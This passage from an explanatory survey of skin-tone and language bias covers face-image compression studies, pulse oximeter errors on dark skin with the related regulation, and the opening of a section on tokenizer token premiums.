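| 2 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 68.5 | 85.9 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 86.1 | 81.0 | 67.1 | 79.9 |
| 4 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 67.3 | 79.2 |
| 5 | 94.9 | 86.0 | 80.2 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 6 (darkest) | 94.8 | 86.6 | 79.4 | 61.8 | 77.7 |

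On the original pictures, the model did slightly better on types 5 and 6 than on types 3 and 4. At quality 5, it did five to seven points worse on types 5 and 6. Compression at quality 95 made almost no difference for any type.

Yucer and colleagues report in their abstract a greater effect on darker skin "by up to 34.55%". That figure is the total drop in accuracy for skin type 5, in percentage points, from 94.87% at quality 95 to 60.32% at quality 5. Accuracy for type 2 fell by 27.9 points over almost the same range, so type 5 lost about 6.7 points more. They also list monolid eyes among the most affected features, but accuracy for monolid eyes fell by 30.1 points, compared with 29.1 for other eyes.

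These figures come from a model trained on racially balanced data, so balance did not prevent the gap. Yucer and colleagues also trained a model on VGGFace2, an unbalanced dataset of 8,631 people. At quality 5, the false match rate in comparisons involving type 5 skin rose by about 16 points with one model and 18 with the other. The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which model, but the difference is small either way.

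At quality 75, the default in much JPEG software, balanced training gave the largest improvement in accuracy and the largest reduction in the spread between categories. Some of this may be because the balanced set had more than three times as many people and the two models used networks of different sizes. Still, the pattern is expected from the error floor, because quality 75 preserves far more detail than quality 5.

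### Whether a model can adapt

Training on compressed images improved accuracy for every skin type. At quality 5, average accuracy across all the features rose from 66.5% to 80.4%. Much of the damage was therefore distortion that a network can learn to ignore, such as the visible edges between blocks.

Training on compressed pictures did not reliably make the results more equal. At quality 5, the gap between types 2 and 5 was 8.1 points for the model trained on original pictures and 9.0 points for the one trained on compressed pictures. Training on compressed pictures narrowed the gap from 5.8 to 4.5 points at quality 10 and left it at about 4 points at quality 15. Information loss may explain some of the remaining gap, but a larger training set might have reduced it further. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because each model trained on compressed pictures was tested only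 at the compression level used in its training.

Storing colour at full resolution lowered false match rates for every category at quality 5. The standard deviation of the rates across categories fell from 3.91 to 3.28 points for the model trained on unbalanced, uncompressed images, and from 0.91 to 0.81 for the one trained on balanced, compressed images. The larger reduction, 15.95%, is in how much the false match rate varies between categories, but the abstract presents it as an improvement in the rate itself. Files with full colour are also larger at the same quality setting, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of colour from that of file size.

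Picture quality could also explain some of the results. The photographs came from the web, and most of the "original" pictures had already been compressed as JPEGs. If photographers had underexposed more of the dark-skinned people, those pictures would have had less contrast to begin with. Photographing the same people at several exposures and compressing every picture equally would separate the effect of skin tone from that of exposure.

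### Fitting a face into a kilobyte

A quality setting of 5 is far below what cameras and websites normally use, but some identity documents need compression that is nearly as drastic. A travel document's barcode that also holds a digital signature has room for perhaps a kilobyte of image data. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) tested codecs by compressing face crops of 112 by 112 pixels, about 37 kilobytes each uncompressed, to 1,024 or 512 bytes. Both work for Innovatrics, a biometrics company, and one of the codecs was their own.

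The table gives the equal error rate, as a percentage, for two groups in Color FERET, a set of photographs taken in controlled conditions. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where missed matches and false matches are equally common. The results come from the weakest of the study's four main recognition models.

| Codec, at 1,024 bytes | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
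| None | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| WebP | 0.48 | 1.42 | 0.94 |
| JPEG | 0.86 | 2.30 | 1.44 |
| JPEG 2000 | 5.19 | 9.85 | 4.66 |

Every codec in the table widened the gap in percentage points, but only JPEG 2000, a later format that the international passport standard also accepts, widened it severely. The ratio between the groups' error rates fell. JPEG tripled the error rate for White people and multiplied it by 2.3 for Black people. Whether bias grew or shrank therefore depends on whether one cares about extra errors per person or relative risk. With ArcFace, a stronger model, JPEG widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups from 0.18 to only 0.58 percentage points.

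The choice of codec matters much more at 512 bytes. With JPEG, the gap between ethnic groups reached 8.3 to 12.3 points, depending on the recognition model. With the company's own codec, which was trained to preserve identity, the gap was 0.4 to 0.5 points on the three recognition models not used in that training.

Compression barely changed the gap in false matches. With the threshold set so that 1% of all comparisons between strangers matched, the gap between ethnic groups was 0.7 to 3.6 points for every codec and for uncompressed pictures. This differs from the 2022 study, where false matches rose most for darker skin. One reason may be that setting the threshold for a fixed overall rate offsets any general rise in strangers' scores. The extra errors in Hurtik and Sochor's tests were mostly missed matches.

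The second set of photographs, which a program had sorted by skin tone, showed no simple trend from light to dark. The darkest group was among the easiest to recognise. Several groups contained only four to seven people, so these results are weak evidence about skin tone in general.

Hurtik and Sochor found that three colour settings of another codec, HEIF, gave the same overall error rate, 0.116%, at a fixed file size, but they did not test how chroma subsampling affects the gap between groups. JPEG 2000 improved considerably when they removed colour and blurred the background, because colour had taken up about two thirds of its space at one resolution. Turning subsampling off is therefore a sensible fix when files can grow, but at a fixed file size, more space for colour leaves less for brightness.

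### Codecs that learn what to keep

JPEG's engineers decided what it would discard. A neural codec learns this from example pictures. One network, the encoder, turns a picture into a short list of numbers, which the codec rounds and packs into a file. A second network, the decoder, turns the numbers back into a picture. Training adjusts both networks to make this sum as small as possible:

D + λR

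*D* is the difference between the original and the reconstruction, usually the average squared error. *R* is the size of the file, and λ sets the penalty for each extra bit. When the file is very small, the decoder has to fill in much of the picture with what was typical in its training data. An unbalanced training set can therefore bias a neural codec, as it can a tokenizer.

*Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine neural codecs for this bias. Five were variational autoencoders, the basic encoder and decoder design (Hyperprior, Joint, GaussianMix-Attn, QRes and VarQRes). HiFiC added a network that judges whether a picture looks real, and three versions of a codec called CDC built the picture with a diffusion process, as many image generators do. The researchers shrank all faces to 64 by 64 pixels and compressed them to between 0.01 and 0.70 bits per pixel. At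 0.1 bits per pixel, a whole face takes up about 51 bytes. The kilobyte in the identity document tests works out at 0.65 bits per pixel, so the harshest settings here compress faces far more than those documents need.

The researchers saw that African faces became lighter in the reconstructions as files shrank, while other faces changed less. The usual compression scores barely reflected this difference. PSNR, which is based on average squared error, and SSIM, which compares local structure, were nearly identical for all four racial groups. LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure similarity, was only slightly worse for African faces.

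PSNR measures the size of errors but not their direction. Suppose a codec makes every pixel of a dark face 10 levels lighter, and makes half the pixels of a light face 10 levels lighter and the other half 10 levels darker. Both images have an average squared error of 100 and a PSNR of 28 decibels, but the dark face now has a lighter skin tone, while the light face looks grainy and keeps its average tone.

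Qiu and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to label six facial features and ran them on the reconstructed faces. For skin type, they counted any type common in the person's racial group as correct, so the test caught faces that had changed to an uncommon type. They defined bias as the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups. Bias appeared in every codec, and it grew as files shrank for skin type, hair type and eye type. The diffusion codecs had the most bias on skin type and HiFiC the least. On eye type, where Asian faces were affected most, HiFiC had the most bias and the diffusion codecs the least.

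The classifiers were also biased. Blurring original photographs without compressing them changed the predicted skin type of more than 30% of the African faces to one uncommon in their group, compared with at most 6% in other groups. Human annotators' accuracy in identifying the skin type of African faces fell by 32% after the strongest compression by one codec, which confirms that the faces had become lighter. The classifier's accuracy fell further, so the measured bias overstates the bias caused by the codec.

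### Training a codec on balanced faces

To test the effect of balancing the training data, Qiu and colleagues trained the same codec designs on three sets of faces. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, of which more than 70% show white people. FaceARG has over 175,000 pictures in roughly equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. FairFace has over 100,000 pictures balanced across seven groups. The researchers tested all the codecs on the same dataset, Racial Faces in the Wild.

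For the Joint codec, training on the balanced FaceARG set reduced the skin-type bias at intermediate file sizes, but not below 0.1 bits per pixel, and the bias still grew as files shrank. Training on FairFace, the other balanced set, did not reduce the bias and sometimes increased it. The researchers suggest that this is because skin types and other features are unevenly spread within each racial group, or because FairFace's more varied poses are harder to compress.

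The three datasets differ in size, pose and source as well as racial balance, so neither the improvement with FaceARG nor the failure with FairFace can be attributed to balance alone. A cleaner test would train on balanced and unbalanced samples of one large dataset with race labels, which CelebA lacks.

The researchers then trained only on the African faces in FaceARG. The bias persisted, perhaps because in Racial Faces in the Wild, 58% of African faces have type 5 skin and 39% have type 6, and a codec trained on a similar mix would favour the lighter majority. They then trained the GaussianMix-Attn codec only on African faces with type 6 skin. Its reconstructions had more accurate skin colour, and the bias stayed low. These training faces came from the same collection as the test faces, which may have helped. The classifier still labelled 30% of the type 6 faces as type 3.

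A codec trained only on the darkest skin will tend to reconstruct dark skin, so this result shows that training data strongly affect the colour a codec defaults to, but it does not provide a codec that works for everyone. Separate codecs for each skin type could work like the television camera with two memories. However, Qiu and colleagues note that few photographs have the necessary labels and that the file would need extra bits to record which codec to use.

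At the smallest file sizes, some loss is unavoidable. At 0.02 bits per pixel, a face is stored in about 82 bits, and many different faces must therefore compress to the same file. Rebalancing the training data affects which details and whose faces the codec reproduces best, but only a larger file lets it distinguish more faces overall. Recording a skin type on a six-point scale takes fewer than three bits, however, so the loss of skin tone results from what the codec learned to preserve. A training objective that penalised changes in skin tone might prevent this loss without a larger file.

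The Innovatrics codec, which works with larger files, had a much milder form of the same fault. It brightened skin by 1.28% for people in the darkest third of skin tones and by 0.23% for people in the lightest third. This had no visible effect on recognition errors.

### The encoders inside image generators

Many image generators work on a compressed version of a picture instead of its pixels. An encoder much like the one in a neural codec produces this version, and a decoder turns the generator's output back into a picture. Some models that handle both text and images also use this kind of encoder to process pictures. The larger model cannot learn from any facial detail the encoder drops.

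Recent tests show that some of these encoders preserve faces better than others. *TokBench* (2025) found that standard scores do not match people's judgements of reconstructed faces and text. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) reports that some encoders that work well for generating images lose a lot of fine detail in faces. Both papers compare encoders, and there is little evidence on whether the losses are greater for some groups of people.

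*VibE* (2025) describes a tool for finding a model's errors and reports an informal check of a face-reconstruction model. An engineer used the tool to search 19,867 CelebA test faces for "dark skin tone" and "pale skin tone", and judged the model's performance on the two groups fairly even. The model did worse on hats and glasses. If the scores behind the engineer's judgement resembled PSNR, they could have missed a change in skin tone, as such scores did for the neural codecs.

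## Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) that has oxygen attached. Healthy people usually have readings of 95% or more. Hospitals use the readings to decide who needs extra oxygen, and software uses them as input to risk scores. Skin colour should not affect the readings, but when oxygen is low, they tend to be higher on dark skin than on light skin, so a patient who needs treatment can appear not to need it.

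Measuring true oxygen saturation requires a blood sample from an artery. Taking one is often painful and captures a single moment, whereas an oximeter works continuously, so most patients never have both measurements. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein et al., 2025) cites a 2018 study of emergency patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had an arterial sample. Because the two measurements are so rarely compared, a systematic error can go unnoticed for a long time.

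### How two colours of light become a percentage

One side of the clip shines red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940 nanometres) through the finger to a detector. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light and somewhat less infrared light than haemoglobin with oxygen. The relative absorption of red and infrared light therefore indicates how much of the haemoglobin is carrying oxygen.

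Skin, bone and the blood in the veins also absorb light. To isolate the arteries, the oximeter uses the pulse, because each heartbeat swells them and slightly reduces the light that gets through. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part. It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

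A fitted line or curve converts R into a percentage. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, give the simplest form:

reading = C₁ − C₂ × R

Textbooks often set C₁ to 110 and C₂ to 25. If each pulse removes 3% of the red light and 3.4% of the infrared, R is 0.88 and the reading is 88%.

Manufacturers find the constants by testing healthy volunteers. Each volunteer has a thin tube in an artery and breathes air with more and more nitrogen, so that their saturation falls in steps. At each step, staff record R and take a blood sample for analysis in a laboratory machine called a co-oximeter. The manufacturer then chooses the constants that best match R to the blood results. The oximeter is thus calibrated to these volunteers, and Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85% of them are light-skinned.

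### Why melanin does not cancel out

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, doesn't pulse. Suppose 100 units of red light normally reach the detector and each heartbeat removes 3 of them. If melanin blocks 70% of the light, 30 units arrive and each heartbeat removes 0.9. The pulse still removes 3%, so R is the same.

This works only if all the red light has the same wavelength. Ordinary oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), whose light typically spreads over more than 20 nanometres. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly, so the light that gets past it contains a larger share of the longer ones. Oxygen-free haemoglobin absorbs less light at these longer red wavelengths. Each pulse therefore removes a smaller share of the red light, so R falls and the reading rises.

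This example uses invented, exaggerated numbers. An LED emits half its light at a shorter red wavelength, where each pulse removes 4% of the light, and half at a longer one, where each pulse removes 2%. The average is 3%, and the reading is 88% as before. If melanin lets through 20% of the shorter-wavelength light and 30% of the longer, the remaining light is 40% shorter-wavelength and 60% longer, so each pulse removes 2.8% of it. R falls to 0.82 and the reading rises to 89.4%, although the blood is the same.

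The error grows as oxygen saturation falls, because it depends on how much haemoglobin is not carrying oxygen. It comes mainly from the red light, because both forms of haemoglobin absorb infrared at a nearly constant rate across the LED's range of wavelengths.

Pologe, You and colleagues (2025), in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, tested this explanation with nail polish that absorbs light in much the same pattern as melanin. A glass slide painted with the polish raised the average wavelength of a red LED's light by about 7 nanometres. The researchers then pumped human blood through artificial fingers at eight oxygen levels. With the painted slide in place, a commercial LED oximeter read too high, especially at low oxygen. A prototype with lasers, which emit almost a single wavelength, gave the same readings with and without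 the slide.

Putcha and colleagues tested the living skin of Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and light patches. This let them compare the two on one animal with the same blood. Under dark skin, the absorption of red light changed less as the oxygen level changed. Together, the experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, although neither shows how large the error is in people.

A pulse oximeter could subtract the error if it also measured how much melanin lies in the light's path. It cannot do this from R alone, because a dark-skinned person at 88% oxygen saturation and a light-skinned person at 89.4% can give the same R. Benner and colleagues add that melanin is unevenly distributed in the skin, so a slight movement of the clip changes how much of it the light crosses. Readings therefore scatter more on dark skin, and correcting for a person's average skin tone cannot remove that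 scatter.

Calibrating on a different mix of volunteers doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose dark skin adds 1.5 points to every reading. A line fitted only to light-skinned volunteers is right for them and reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin. A line fitted to equal numbers of each reads 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 too high on dark skin. A line fitted only to dark-skinned volunteers is right for them and reads 1.5 points too low on light skin, which causes false alarms. The gap between the groups is 1.5 points in all three cases. Balancing the volunteers only splits the error between the groups, but that may still be worth doing, because readings that are too high can hide low oxygen, and a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm.

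### What hospital records showed

Researchers have reported the effect of skin pigment since at least 1987, but Pologe and colleagues credit a 2020 study with bringing it back to public attention. The study used records from the University of Michigan Hospital and from intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, where patients had an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test within ten minutes of each other. Among readings from 92% to 96%, which would usually reassure a doctor, the researchers counted how often the true saturation was below 88%, a mismatch doctors call occult, or hidden, hypoxaemia.

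| Patients | Hidden low oxygen, Black patients | Hidden low oxygen, White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation barely changed them (11.4% and 3.6%).

Later studies mostly found a gap in the same direction, but often a smaller one. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* (Andrist et al., 2022) found hidden low oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black patients and 5.8% from White patients among 1,061 children. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (Al-Halawani et al., 2023) lists an intensive care study of 26,603 people with rates of 6.2% for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. It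 also includes a study of about 151,000 patients in which the average error was +0.6 points for Black patients and −0.2 for White patients. The spread of errors differed much more, at 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for White patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena et al., 2022) cites a study of 19 Black adults that found no significant difference in accuracy by race.

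Hospital records can also overstate how much of the gap the oximeter causes. The share of reassuring readings that come from patients with low oxygen depends on how common low oxygen is, as well as on the device. Suppose an oximeter performs identically in two groups, giving a reassuring reading of 92–96% to 20% of people whose true saturation is below 88% and to 60% of everyone else. If 5% of group A and 15% of group B have saturation below 88%, then 1.7% of the reassuring readings in A are wrong, compared with 5.6% in B. The rate is about three times as high in B even though the device is unbiased.

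In 2022, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory panel accepted that oximeters perform differently on dark skin. But the panel also said that other factors, including poor blood flow to the finger, explain some of the difference, according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Poor blood flow also seems to worsen the effect of pigment, so the two causes are hard to separate in very ill patients.

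The evidence that oximeter errors harm patients is weaker than the evidence that the errors occur. Parr and colleagues' *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024), a review that pooled earlier studies, found that patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed fairly consistently do worse than others. But low oxygen is a sign of serious illness, and most studies measured the missed cases and their outcomes separately. The review found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about how much the errors contribute to worse outcomes for Black patients.

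### Five oximeters from the NHS home scheme

During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service (NHS) gave oximeters to patients at home. Its guidance told them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or less. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models from the scheme on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. They placed the devices on a patient's finger just before staff took an arterial sample, which gave 11,018 pairs of measurements.

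The design avoids several weaknesses of the hospital records. The researchers recruited extra patients with darker skin and used a spectrophotometer to measure skin tone from reflected light, instead of using race. They expressed skin tone as the individual typology angle, which combines the skin's lightness and yellowness and ranges from large positive values for light skin to negative values for dark skin. They also compared readings at the same true saturation, so differences in how many patients had low oxygen could not produce the gap.

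All five oximeters read higher on darker skin. At the same true saturation, readings for a typical dark-skinned patient (−44°) averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than for a typical light-skinned one (46°), depending on the device. Some devices read above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or lower, a reading that would have given a patient at home no reason to call a doctor. The rate of such readings was 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. On the same device, it was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin.

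The standard accuracy score hardly registered this. It is the root mean square error, usually written A_rms, which combines the average error and the scatter around it:

A_rms = √(average error² + spread²)

Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in this score across skin tones. In an invented example of how that can happen, a patient's true saturation is 88%, an alarm sounds when the reading is below 92%, and the oximeter's errors follow a bell curve.

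| Average error | Spread | Accuracy score | Low oxygen missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9% |
| 1.5 too high | 3.0 | 3.35 | 20% |
| 1.5 too low | 3.0 | 3.35 | 3% |
| 0 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 12% |

A shift of 1.5 points raises the score by about a tenth and more than doubles the missed cases. The score squares the shift and the scatter before adding them, so the shift adds 2.25 to the 9 from scatter. The score also doesn't reflect the direction of error, a weakness it shares with the PSNR scores for compressed faces. Three devices with a score of 3.35 miss 3%, 12% and 20% of cases, and all three would meet the international standard, which accepts scores up to 4.

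In the NHS study, all five oximeters also read too high when the patient's oxygen saturation was low and too low when it was high. Dark skin raised the readings in both cases, which made the error worse at low saturation and often smaller at high saturation, so a score taken over the whole range can look equally good for all skin tones. Dark-skinned patients also had fewer false alarms than light-skinned ones, and false alarms can lead to unnecessary oxygen treatment. The researchers therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin, although the readings are clearly less safe for dark-skinned patients with dangerously low oxygen.

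The choice of device mattered as much as skin tone. The worst model for light skin would miss 26.9% of cases in light-skinned patients, while the best model for dark skin would miss only 7.6% in dark-skinned patients. Replacing the worst models would prevent many missed cases in all patients, but would not by itself close the gap between skin tones.

The patients were critically ill and on ventilators, and many may have had poor circulation in their fingers, so the gap could be smaller among people at home. Only 16% of the blood samples showed a saturation of 92% or lower. The study did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use. Two earlier studies of about 400 patients each reached different conclusions about whether skin tone matters, but both classified skin tone by eye, which may have hidden a shift this small.

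### Systems that use the readings

The best evidence that the error affects other systems comes from fixed scoring rules. Sleep clinics testing for sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep, often count a drop in airflow as an event only if the person's oxygen also falls. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of this rule by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. They found that the oxygen test caught roughly 20% fewer of the events detected from airflow in Black participants than in White ones, an undercount that makes the condition look milder.

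The physics predicts this. The rule uses the fall in oxygen, so a constant error would cancel out, but an overestimate that grows as oxygen drops makes each fall look smaller. If a person's saturation falls from 96% to 92%, and the oximeter is right at 96% but a point too high at 92%, it shows a fall of three points, and a rule that requires four would miss the event. However, sleep studies rarely include arterial samples, so it is hard to rule out real differences in how far oxygen fell.

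Other rules allow oximeter readings in place of arterial measurements. Putcha and colleagues point out that two widely used scores for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, were validated with arterial oxygen, but common online calculators also accept oximeter readings. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, requires a saturation below 88% before it pays for home oxygen in some cases, and it accepts either measurement. A patient whose true saturation is 87% but whose oximeter reads 89% could be refused coverage.

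A trained model could do better than a fixed rule, depending on what it learns to predict. If its training labels come from arterial blood samples, it can learn that a reading of 94% is less reassuring for some patients. If the labels come from later oximeter readings, as in a model that warns when a patient's reading will fall below 90%, the same error is in both the input and the label. The model can then score well for every group in testing and still miss low oxygen in dark-skinned patients. Adding more records from those patients would not fix this, because the new records would contain the same error.

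Even with arterial samples as labels, balancing the training data does not give a model that sees only the oximeter reading the right risk for either group. From pooled hospital data, Benner and colleagues calculate that when the reading is 94%, the true saturation is below 88% in 14% of Black patients and 7% of White patients. If such readings are equally common in both groups, a model trained on data that are 10% Black will learn a risk of 7.7%. With balanced data, it will learn 10.5%, which is still too low for Black patients and further from the right figure for White patients. If the model also receives each patient's race, it can learn both figures.

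But race is a poor proxy for skin tone, which affects the light. The 14% figure averages over people whose skin ranges from light to very dark, so it overstates the risk for some and understates it for others. A dark-skinned Indian patient may get the average for a category that also includes much lighter-skinned people. Race is used here to correct an instrument, as group membership was in the invented test that read one point too high, but skin tone would correct it much better.

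Adjusting the reading cannot recover all of the lost accuracy. In the Michigan data, a patient with a true saturation below 88% had a lower reading than a patient without in 84% of possible pairs of Black patients and 89% of possible pairs of White patients. Adding the same number of points to every reading would not change their order, so it would not change these percentages. The lower percentage for Black patients must have another cause, such as greater scatter in the readings or a different mix of illness. Martin and colleagues also found that this percentage tended to fall as skin got darker.

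### Correcting for a skin tone nobody recorded

*Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* (Chan, Rathod and Franklin, 2025) lists eight earlier attempts to correct oximeters for skin tone, some using machine learning, and concludes that none is yet suitable for clinical use. One attempt adjusted readings by the typology angle, reducing the error on dark skin but increasing it on other skin tones.

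Their own method adds a melanin term to the curve that converts R into a reading:

reading = aR² + (b + c₁m²)R + c

Here *m* is the fraction of the outer skin layer's volume that is melanin, and the other letters are constants. With the fitted constants, an R of 0.6 corresponds to a saturation of 91.8% for very light skin (*m* = 0.01) and 88.5% for darker skin (*m* = 0.10). The researchers fitted the curve to a computer simulation of light passing through six layers of skin at saturations from 50% to 100%. A curve fitted only to the lightest skin had a maximum error of 46.67%, and adding the melanin term cut this to 3.21%.

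The researchers got these results on the same simulated skin they used to fit the curve, and they did not test a device on people. The simulated sensor measures light reflected from the skin, whereas a finger clip measures light that passes through the fingertip. The method also needs a melanin estimate accurate to within 5%.

Hospital staff do not routinely measure skin pigmentation, and health records do not consistently include it, according to Burrow, Jakachira and colleagues (2025) in *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*. Devices that measure it cost $5,000 to $20,000 each. The study therefore tested a phone camera, which came close to a professional meter in a dark room with the flash off and the exposure fixed. The test included only four people, and the results changed considerably with exposure and lighting.

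Their measurements also show that one skin-tone number per person may not be enough. For the two volunteers with the darkest skin, the typology angle was −44° and −53° on the back of the finger, but 8° and 14° on the palm side. Another volunteer had much lighter skin on the back of the finger (−4°) but also had an angle of 8° on the palm side. An oximeter's light crosses both sides. Pologe and colleagues add that dark-skinned people often have much darker skin just behind the nail than under it, so the error depends on the size of the finger and how far it goes into the clip. A skin tone recorded once from the back of the hand would not capture these differences.

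Another approach is to compare each patient's oximeter reading with the saturation of their arterial blood and use the result to judge later readings. Valbuena and colleagues studied this in patients at US veterans' hospitals. White patients whose two measurements had recently matched closely were unlikely to have a saturation below 88% when a later oximeter reading was normal. A match gave less reassurance for Black patients, because the errors in their readings were larger on average and more variable.

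### Replacing the LED

Lasers address the cause of the bias. They emit light of almost a single wavelength, which melanin dims without changing its colour, so melanin's effect cancels out as the original design assumed. No one then has to record the patient's skin tone.

Pologe and colleagues compared four copies of their laser prototype with two commercial LED oximeters on 18 volunteers. Nine had skin in the three darkest shades of the ten-point Monk scale, and nine in the three lightest. Each volunteer wore all six devices while breathing air with less and less oxygen. The table gives the average error in percentage points, except in the last row.

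| | Rad-97 (LED) | PM1000N (LED) | Laser prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | +3.07 | +3.25 | +0.26 |
| Lighter skin | +2.27 | +1.03 | −0.01 |
| Gap | 0.80 | 2.22 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy score, everyone | 3.77 | 3.24 | 1.90 |

The lasers had the smallest gap and the best overall score. But with only nine people in each group, one unusual finger can change a group's average, so the study is too small to show that the gap has gone, which is what the paper's title suggests. The main statistical test compared the scatter of hundreds of readings from these 18 people, not the gap between the groups. The Rad-97 read more than 2 points too high on light skin, so part of the lasers' advantage is unrelated to pigment. The Rad-97's readings scattered slightly less on dark skin than on light skin, contrary to what Benner and colleagues would expect.

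The analysis also left out readings taken when the laser device detected a weak pulse. Poor circulation is common in intensive care and seems to make pigment errors worse, so the lasers most need testing in those conditions. Four of the five researchers worked for Zynex, the company that owns the prototype, and the FDA had not approved it when they published.

Benner and colleagues estimate how much such a device could help, using the average error and spread for Black and White patients from Parr and colleagues' review. They drew a straight line through each pair of values and extended it to zero melanin, where the average error would be −0.27 points and the spread 3.1. Hidden low oxygen would then fall by 83% among Black patients and 65% among White patients, who also have melanin in their skin. The prediction depends on extending each line well beyond its only two points and on melanin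 causing the whole difference between the groups. If illness or circulation explains part of that difference, lasers will achieve less.

Laser diodes are fairly cheap, but designers must make sure the concentrated beam doesn't overheat the skin. Filters could narrow an LED's range of wavelengths instead, but they are expensive and their effect depends on the angle of the incoming light. Benner and colleagues suspect that manufacturers will not change the design until regulators require smaller errors.

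### What regulators ask for

According to Martin and colleagues, the international standard for pulse oximeters requires measurements from only ten people and relies on the accuracy score alone. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test devices on a range of skin tones, but did not require it. Sleep Review reports that researchers searched the FDA's public summaries of cleared oximeters for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, compared with 4.1% before the recommendation. Some companies may have tested on darker skin without saying so in the summary.

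In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that would make testing of pulse oximeters considerably stricter. It recommends testing at least 150 people, with 20 to 24 paired measurements each, and recording their skin tone both on the Monk scale and as a typology angle. At least a quarter of participants should come from each of the scale's light, medium and dark ranges. Manufacturers would have to report how much the average error varies with skin tone, along with overall accuracy. Devices that perform comparably across skin tones could be labeled as such, and the FDA expects some existing models to qualify. MedTech Dive reports that the agency also wants makers of oximeters already on sale to re-evaluate them, and plans to publish an online list of those that pass.

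Martin and colleagues think the criteria are too loose. At the saturations they studied, the draft would accept a difference in average error of 1.5 points across 100 degrees of typology angle. That is about the largest gap they found in the NHS devices, and in the illustration above it raises the share of missed cases from 9% to 20%. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, a group of oximeter researchers welcomed the draft but warned that without changes it could have unintended negative consequences.

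The guidance is still a draft nearly two years later. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is on the FDA's second-tier list for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit. Even the final version will not be binding. The international standard is also under revision, and Pologe and colleagues say that a 2025 draft would require at least 24 people, including six from the three darkest Monk shades and six from the three lightest.

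Manufacturers have begun to advertise how their devices perform across skin tones without waiting for the final rules. Medtronic says its FDA-cleared Nell-EQ processor supports more consistent readings across skin tones. The FDA cleared a Philips clip sensor in July 2026 with an accuracy score of 1.6 across diverse skin tones, according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026).

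A score that low is more informative than one of 3 or 4 because it limits how large a shift could be. If dark-skinned people alone had a score of 1.6 and all of it came from overestimation, a true saturation of 88% would read 89.6%, and an alarm set at 92% would still sound. But a score that pools everyone could hide a larger error in one group. Scatter is also greater in hospital patients than in laboratory volunteers. It was about 4 points in the pooled hospital data, enough for a small shift to hide many cases.

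## How many more tokens the same text needs in other languages

Most current tokenizers can record any text exactly, because they spell out in bytes whatever their vocabulary lacks, but they are biased in that they need more tokens for some languages than for others. With the tokenizer that OpenAI uses for GPT-4o and GPT-5, a sentence of 20 tokens in English needs about 27 in French and 100 in Odia, a language of eastern India. These differences matter because users usually pay by the token, and a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its *context window*.

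### Defining the token premium

The *token premium* compares the length of a text in one language with the length of its translation in a reference language, usually English:

premium = tokens in the texts in language L / tokens in the same texts in English

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared token counts across languages using FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences translated by humans into some 200 languages. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs about 52,400 tokens for the English sentences and 82,500 for the Hindi ones, so the premium for Hindi, the ratio of the two counts, is 1.57.

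The ratio between two languages should be calculated from total token counts. If a phrase grows from 2 tokens to 6 in translation and a paragraph from 100 to 150, the total grows from 102 to 156, so a customer charged per token pays 1.53 times as much. Averaging the two ratios would give 2.25.

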